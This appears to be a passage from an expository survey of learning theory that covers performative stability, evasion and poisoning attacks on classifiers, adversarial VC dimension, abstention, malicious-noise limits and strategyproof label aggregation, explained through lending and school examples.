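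Now suppose the school retrains on *all* its past data, so that each forecast is the average of the outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. A forecast drawn at random from a long list of these is nearly always close to 1/2. About half of the students get support and graduate, and the other half get no support and don't graduate. The average squared error is close to 0.25, and no single forecast does better on those students.

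The general theorem covers any *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average regret shrinks to zero over time. Regret here compares the deployed models with the best single model *on the data that the deployed models produced*. The previous section's regret is closer to a measure of optimality because it compared the learner's mistakes with those the best rule would make after people had responded to that rule.

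To prove this, let the algorithm deploy θ₁ to θ_T, and draw one fresh case from the distribution of each. The mixture's expected loss is the average expected loss of these models, each on its own distribution. An alternative model's expected loss on the pooled data is its average over the same distributions. Each case comes from the distribution of the model in use at the time, so the losses on the drawn cases equal these expected losses on average. The mixture's expected loss therefore exceeds the alternative's by at most the regret divided by T, which makes the mixture stable to within that amount.

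The proof doesn't depend on how the data respond to the model, so the response can be arbitrarily strong or abrupt. For the school, the bound after T rounds is (ln T + 1)/T, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each case, gives a stable mixture for any convex loss with bounded slopes, but the error shrinks more slowly, at a rate of 1/√T. Farina and Perdomo also extend the theorem to several companies whose predictions affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps, and to populations that react to the whole history of models.

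Convexity matters, though, because the theorem needs a no-regret algorithm, and there may be none for plain classification error. In the earlier road example, where the app can only predict "heavy" or "clear", any mixture of the two predictions is wrong at least 60% of the time. But on the pooled data, at least one of the two fixed predictions is wrong at most half the time, so no mixture is stable. If the app instead published a probability of heavy traffic and measured its squared error, the theorem would apply.

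Mixing also does not necessarily bring a learner closer to an optimal model. In the school example, the mixture is also nearly optimal, since no forecast has an error below 0.25. But in the advertising example, the zero level that retraining reaches is already stable without mixing and earns the shop nothing. Farina and Perdomo leave open which response maps make stable models optimal.

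## Hostile test cases and dishonest training data

An attacker, unlike an applicant who games a rule, always wants the decision to be wrong. In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters a case after training, for example by slightly changing a picture so that a classifier mislabels it. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker tampers with the training records. A learner can withstand evasion with about as many records as ordinary PAC learning requires, as long as it may use rules from outside its class. Poisoning limits the learner's accuracy no matter how many records it has.

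### Robust loss and the adversarial VC dimension

Let U(x) be the set of values that an attacker can present in place of x, including x itself. The *robust loss* of a rule h is

Pr[h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)].

A rule therefore has to give the right label at every value within the attacker's reach. In image recognition, U(x) usually contains every picture that differs from x by a small amount in each pixel. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) reproduces a well-known picture of a school bus that a classifier labels as an ostrich after such a change. In the earlier lending example, each score could move by 0.1 in whichever direction caused a mistake, so the 20% error was the robust loss of the 0.6 cut-off.

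*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) replaces each rule h with a corrupted version that accepts x if h accepts everything in U(x), refuses x if h refuses everything in U(x), and otherwise outputs a third value that counts as wrong whatever the label. For the 0.6 cut-off, the corrupted rule outputs this third value for scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

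The *adversarial VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of labelled cases on which the corrupted rules produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. If this dimension is a, ERM on the robust loss needs at most on the order of (a log(a/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² records. If the attacker can move every case by up to the same limited distance, a is n + 1 for half-spaces with n features, the same as the ordinary VC dimension.

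For other classes, a can be much larger. Suppose each rule accepts a single point on a grid, so the VC dimension is 1, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1. Two defaulters have the features (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

| The point that the rule accepts | Decision on (−1, 1) | Decision on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Wrong | Wrong |
| (1, 0) | Right | Wrong |
| (0, 1) | Wrong | Right |
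| (1, 1) | Right | Right |

The four rules produce all four patterns, so a is at least 2. With n coordinates, the same construction gives at least n.

### Attackers as people with preferences

In the model of Sundaram and colleagues, r measures how much a person wants approval. An evasion attack is the special case in which every defaulter has r = 1, every good borrower has r = −1, and U(x) contains the values that cost at most 1 to reach. The lender is then wrong about a person exactly when that person gets the decision they prefer. Patterns of right and wrong answers therefore correspond to patterns of decisions, and the adversarial VC dimension equals the strategic VC dimension for these two preferences.

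A wider range of preferences can increase the strategic VC dimension. For any number n, Sundaram and colleagues give a class whose strategic VC dimension is n, although its ordinary VC dimension is 1 and its adversarial VC dimension is also 1 for an attacker of any fixed strength. The extra label patterns arise because some people want approval more than others and will change their features more to get it.

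### Learnable, but only with rules from outside the class

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even when some rule in the class has zero robust loss.

Their construction can be described with 300 creditworthy people. An attacker can alter each person's file in a huge number of ways. Every rule in the class approves all 300 original files, but for each of 100 people it refuses one altered version of the file, which no other rule refuses. The class has one rule for every choice of 100 people.

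Suppose applicants come only from 200 of the 300 people, all equally likely, and the target is the rule whose weak spots are at the other 100. The lender draws 100 records, all showing repayment. A proper learner must choose a rule with 100 weak spots. It can avoid the people in its sample, but it can't tell which of the others will apply. At least half of those others will, so on average at least 50 of the weak spots fall on the 200 applicants, for an average robust loss of at least 25%. Similar examples exist for every sample size, and Montasser and colleagues combine them into one class that no proper learner can learn with any number of records.

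An improper learner can succeed in this example by taking a majority vote among any three different rules. No two rules refuse the same altered file, so the vote approves every file. Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper learner can use a similar approach to robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the attacker can do and whether or not the class contains a perfect rule. In ordinary PAC learning, a proper learner such as ERM is enough for these classes.

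### As few records as ordinary PAC learning

The number of records the 2019 learner needs may be exponential in the VC dimension d. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) reduced this to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε when a perfect rule exists. A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently obtained the same rate and proved that order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough in the agnostic case. Up to constants, these are the best possible rates for ordinary PAC learning, so no robust learner can improve on them for every attacker.

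Both learners use *bagging*, which trains many rules on random parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version trains a rule on every subset of the sample, using ERM for the robust loss, and takes a majority vote of all these rules.

Their proof for the case with a perfect rule uses q, the number of records that a vote trained on all the other records would get wrong. Each of these q records has an altered version on which the vote fails, and the proof fixes one such version for each. At least half of the rules trained without the record are wrong about this version, while every rule trained with the record is right about it. So a rule that is wrong about one of the q fixed versions must have been trained on a subset that left out the corresponding record.

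A counting argument then shows that at least a sixteenth of all subsets lead to rules that are wrong about q/5 or more of the fixed versions. By Sauer's lemma, the rules in H can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of mistakes on q versions, so some pattern with at least q/5 mistakes must come from at least a fraction (1/16)(d/(eq))^d of all subsets. But the subsets that produce this pattern all leave out the same q/5 or more records, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do that. Both bounds can hold only if q is at most 60d.

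The proof fixes a single altered version of each case, so it can use the ordinary VC dimension and does not depend on the adversarial VC dimension, which may be infinite. With m records, a vote trained on all but one of them has an average robust loss of at most 60d/m. For d = 1, about 1,200 records bring this bound down to 5%. A further step gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

A random selection of subsets is enough, since nobody could train a rule on every subset of 1,200 records. The number of subsets the learner needs depends on the *dual VC dimension*, which is the VC dimension after rules and cases swap roles. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 for d = 10, although for half-spaces it is about the same as d. Montasser proves that for some classes, a learner with access to the class only through robust ERM must run it at least as many times as the dual VC dimension.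 With fewer runs, its robust loss exceeds 20% with probability at least 1/3, however many records it has. In ordinary PAC learning, three runs of ERM and a vote are enough.

Defending against an attacker can still require extra data on some distributions. The 2019 paper cites an example by Schmidt and others, in which cases form two bell-shaped clusters in n dimensions. A constant number of records is enough to learn an accurate rule, but a robust one needs at least on the order of √n/log n. This is consistent with the new theorems because they compare the worst distributions for each problem. Neural networks trained to resist attacks also tend to do much worse on new pictures than on their training pictures. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting might reduce this gap, but they did not test it.

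A lender that needs something close to a single rule from its class can get it by accepting a slightly weaker guarantee. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) compares the learner's performance against the real attacker with the best rule's performance against an attacker with a somewhat longer reach. The paper's learner outputs a rule similar to one in the class, and the number of records it needs grows only linearly with the VC dimension. Even with this tolerance, some classes of VC dimension 1 have no fully proper learner.

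### Why improper learning does not rescue gaming

Filmus and colleagues built their unlearnable class on the real line from the same idea as the 2019 example. Each rule in the class accepts only its own isolated scores. When applicants game these rules, no learner succeeds, even one that may publish rules from outside the class.

If attackers alter the scores instead, the lender needs no records to find the best rule, which is to refuse everybody. Every rule in the class refuses almost all the scores an attacker could give any one person, so an attacker can always get a good borrower refused. Refusing everybody is equally wrong about good borrowers but never wrong about defaulters, so it has the lowest robust loss in the class on every distribution.

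The two problems differ in which true labels are possible. Suppose the induced class can label 200 people in every possible way. Then for any pattern of repayment and default among them, some rule makes no mistakes once people have gamed it, so any pattern could be the true one. By the no-free-lunch argument, a lender with 100 records, even one using an improper learner, will misclassify half of the people it has not seen, on average over all the patterns.

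In the example with 300 creditworthy people, the class also produces an enormous number of patterns, but they are patterns of mistakes, because everybody repays whichever rule is the target. The learner only has to avoid the mistakes, not work out which pattern is true. A vote among the rules does this because they make mistakes on different people.

The adversarial and strategic VC dimensions can be equal while the learning problems differ, because the two problems allow different preferences. In Sundaram and colleagues' general problem, people with either label may want either decision. An attacker always wants the wrong decision, which rules out the combinations of label and preference that make learning impossible.

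Every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable despite gaming if the lender uses the loss from *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, which also penalizes a rule when anyone has to change their features to be accepted. To avoid a penalty, the rule must approve a good borrower's original features and refuse every value that a defaulter can present. This is a robust loss in which the attacker can alter only defaulters' files, and the paper adapts the 2019 theorem to show that an improper learner always succeeds. However, the lender gives up rules that rely on good borrowers changing their features.

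### When an alteration changes the right answer

The robust loss compares the decision on an altered case with the label of the original. This makes sense if the alterations are too small to change the correct label, as with slight pixel changes to a photo of a school bus. It makes less sense for handwritten digits, where a few extra strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

Gourdeau studies a definition of error that compares the decision with the true label of the altered case. It resembles the improvement loss, except that an attacker can move people to refused values as well as accepted ones. Under this definition, no non-trivial class is learnable for every distribution, even if the attacker can change only one yes-or-no attribute.

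Suppose every applicant has a job reference but no savings statement, and they all repay. Two rules in the class agree about these applicants but disagree about people who have both documents. The lender has no records of people with both, so it can't tell which rule is right. If an attacker then adds a savings statement to every file, any answer the lender gives for these files will be wrong for all of them under one of the two rules. An improper learner faces the same problem, since it also has to give an answer for people with both documents.

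A learner can overcome this with another source of information. In Gourdeau's model, it can query whether its rule agrees with the true one everywhere within some distance of a training case, and it receives a counterexample if not. Robust learning becomes possible for every distribution when that distance equals the attacker's reach, but remains impossible for a wide variety of classes when the distance is any shorter.

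### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

All these results assume that the learner knows what the attacker can do. If test cases can be anything, no rule that always gives an answer has a useful guarantee, but a rule that sometimes abstains can have one. In 2020, Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser introduced *PQ learning*, a model that allows abstention. The learner receives labelled cases from a training distribution P and unlabelled cases from an arbitrary test distribution Q. It must make few mistakes on Q and rarely abstain on P.

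The learner can use the unlabelled cases to decide where to abstain. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 applicants from an old pool whose scores are spread evenly over [0, 1], and all 1,000 defaulted. The true rule might refuse everyone, or it might approve a narrow band of scores that contains none of the records. If the lender knew nothing about new applicants, it would have to abstain on every score it had not seen, which for real-valued scores means nearly everybody. If it sees that a fifth of new applicants score between 0.300 and 0.301, where it has no records, it can abstain on that band alone, which covers only 0.1% of the old pool.

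The same idea extends to any class of finite VC dimension that contains the true rule. The lender looks for two rules in the class that both fit the old records but disagree about more than, say, 5% of the new applicants. It abstains wherever they disagree, then searches again among the remaining applicants until no two rules disagree about more than 5% of all the new applicants. Each round removes at least 5% of the new applicants, so there are at most 20 rounds. Rules that fit a large set of old records disagree about very few people in the old pool. If every pair disagrees about at most 0.1% of that pool, the lender abstains on at most 2% of it. The true rule also fits the records, so after the last round the lender can use any rule that fits them and misjudge at most 5% of all the new applicants.

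The guarantee puts no limit on how often the lender abstains on new applicants. If they are all unfamiliar, the lender may have to send every one to a loan officer. The guarantee also requires the same rule to label old and new cases. An applicant who hides a debt breaks this requirement, because the altered file may be identical to that of someone who repays. And if applicants change their files again once they know where the lender abstains, the unlabelled cases no longer describe them. Montasser cites two papers from 2026 that extend abstention to attackers who insert cases one at a time.

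### How many corrupted records a learner can tolerate

Valiant described malicious errors in training data in 1985, and Kearns and Li analysed the model in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). With probability 1 − η, each training example is drawn from the distribution and labelled correctly. With probability η, an adversary who knows the target, the distribution and the learner's method can supply any instance and label.

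No learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches

ε/(1 + ε),

which is about 4.8% for ε = 0.05. This holds for any class with two rules that agree on one instance and disagree on another.

Suppose 95% of applicants score 800 and repay, and the other 5% score 610. One rule in the class approves both scores, and another approves only 800. The lender has 2,100 records, of which 2,000 are honest and 100 come from an adversary. About 100 of the honest records are for applicants who scored 610. If those applicants repay, the adversary adds 100 false defaults at 610, and if they default, it adds 100 false repayments. Either way, the lender sees about 100 repayments and 100 defaults at 610, so it can only guess which rule is right, and a wrong guess gives an error of 5%. With ten times as many records and the same share corrupted, the records at 610 would still be evenly split.

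The general formula comes from setting the honest and false records at the disputed score equal, so that (1 − η)ε = η.

ERM nearly reaches this limit when the class has finite VC dimension and contains the true rule. On a large sample, the true rule disagrees only with corrupted records, which make up a share η of the data. A rule with true error e disagrees with at least a share (1 − η)e of the data, even if it agrees with every corrupted record. ERM can therefore choose it over the true rule only if (1 − η)e ≤ η, so e is at most η/(1 − η). If 4% of the records are corrupted, ERM's error is at most 4.2%, plus a sampling error that vanishes as the sample grows.

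Random mistakes in the labels do far less damage than an adversary who controls 20% of the records, who can keep the error at 25% however many records the lender collects. If 20% of labels flip at random instead, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the records on average, and a rule with true error e disagrees with 20% + 0.6e. The true rule still has the fewest expected disagreements, so with enough records ERM finds a rule as accurate as the lender wants.

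Whether corruption can be tolerated also depends on the learner. If the cut-off is set at the lowest score among people who repaid, one fabricated repayment record can ruin it, while ERM counts that record as one disagreement among many.

In the malicious model, the adversary controls a random subset of the records. In the *nasty-noise* model of Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which records to replace, so it could delete every honest record with a score of 610. Blanc, Huang, Malkin and Servedio (2026) showed that the two models are nevertheless equivalent for efficient learning when the learner must succeed on every distribution.

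### Labellers who want their own way

People who supply labels may have a stake in the result without wanting the learner to fail. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) studied labellers who each want the learned rule to match their own opinion. They showed that a learner can sometimes ensure, without checking any labels, that labellers gain nothing by lying.

Suppose five branch managers each report what they think the cut-off should be, and their honest opinions are 560, 580, 600, 640 and 720. If the lender uses the average, the cut-off is 620. The manager who wants 720 can report 1,000 instead, which raises the average to 676.

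If the lender uses the median, the cut-off is 600, and it stays at 600 when this manager reports 1,000. A report below 600 would lower the median and take it further from 720. The manager whose opinion is 600 already has the cut-off they prefer, and the same reasoning as for the first manager applies to the rest, so no manager gains by lying.

Both methods are forms of ERM. The average minimizes the sum of squared differences from the reports, so a more extreme report pulls it further. The median minimizes the sum of absolute differences, so all that matters about a report is which side of the median it falls on. Dekel and colleagues proved that ERM with absolute loss keeps labellers honest for a wide range of regression problems, as long as each labeller cares about only one case.

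A labeller who cares about several cases can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose one manager handles three regions and thinks their cut-offs should be 500, 700 and 700, while another handles two regions and thinks both should be 500. The lender uses the median of the five reports as a single cut-off for every region. If both managers are honest, the median is 500, which differs from the first manager's preferred cut-offs by a total of 400 points. If that manager instead reports 700 for all three regions, the median becomes 700 and the total falls to 200.

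The lender can remove the reason to lie by doing the same calculation on the manager's behalf. It replaces each manager's reports with that manager's own median, repeated once per region, and then takes the overall median. In this example the result is again 700. The total difference from the five honest opinions is 600 points, compared with 400 for a cut-off of 500. For a single number like this one, the method's total is never more than three times the smallest possible.
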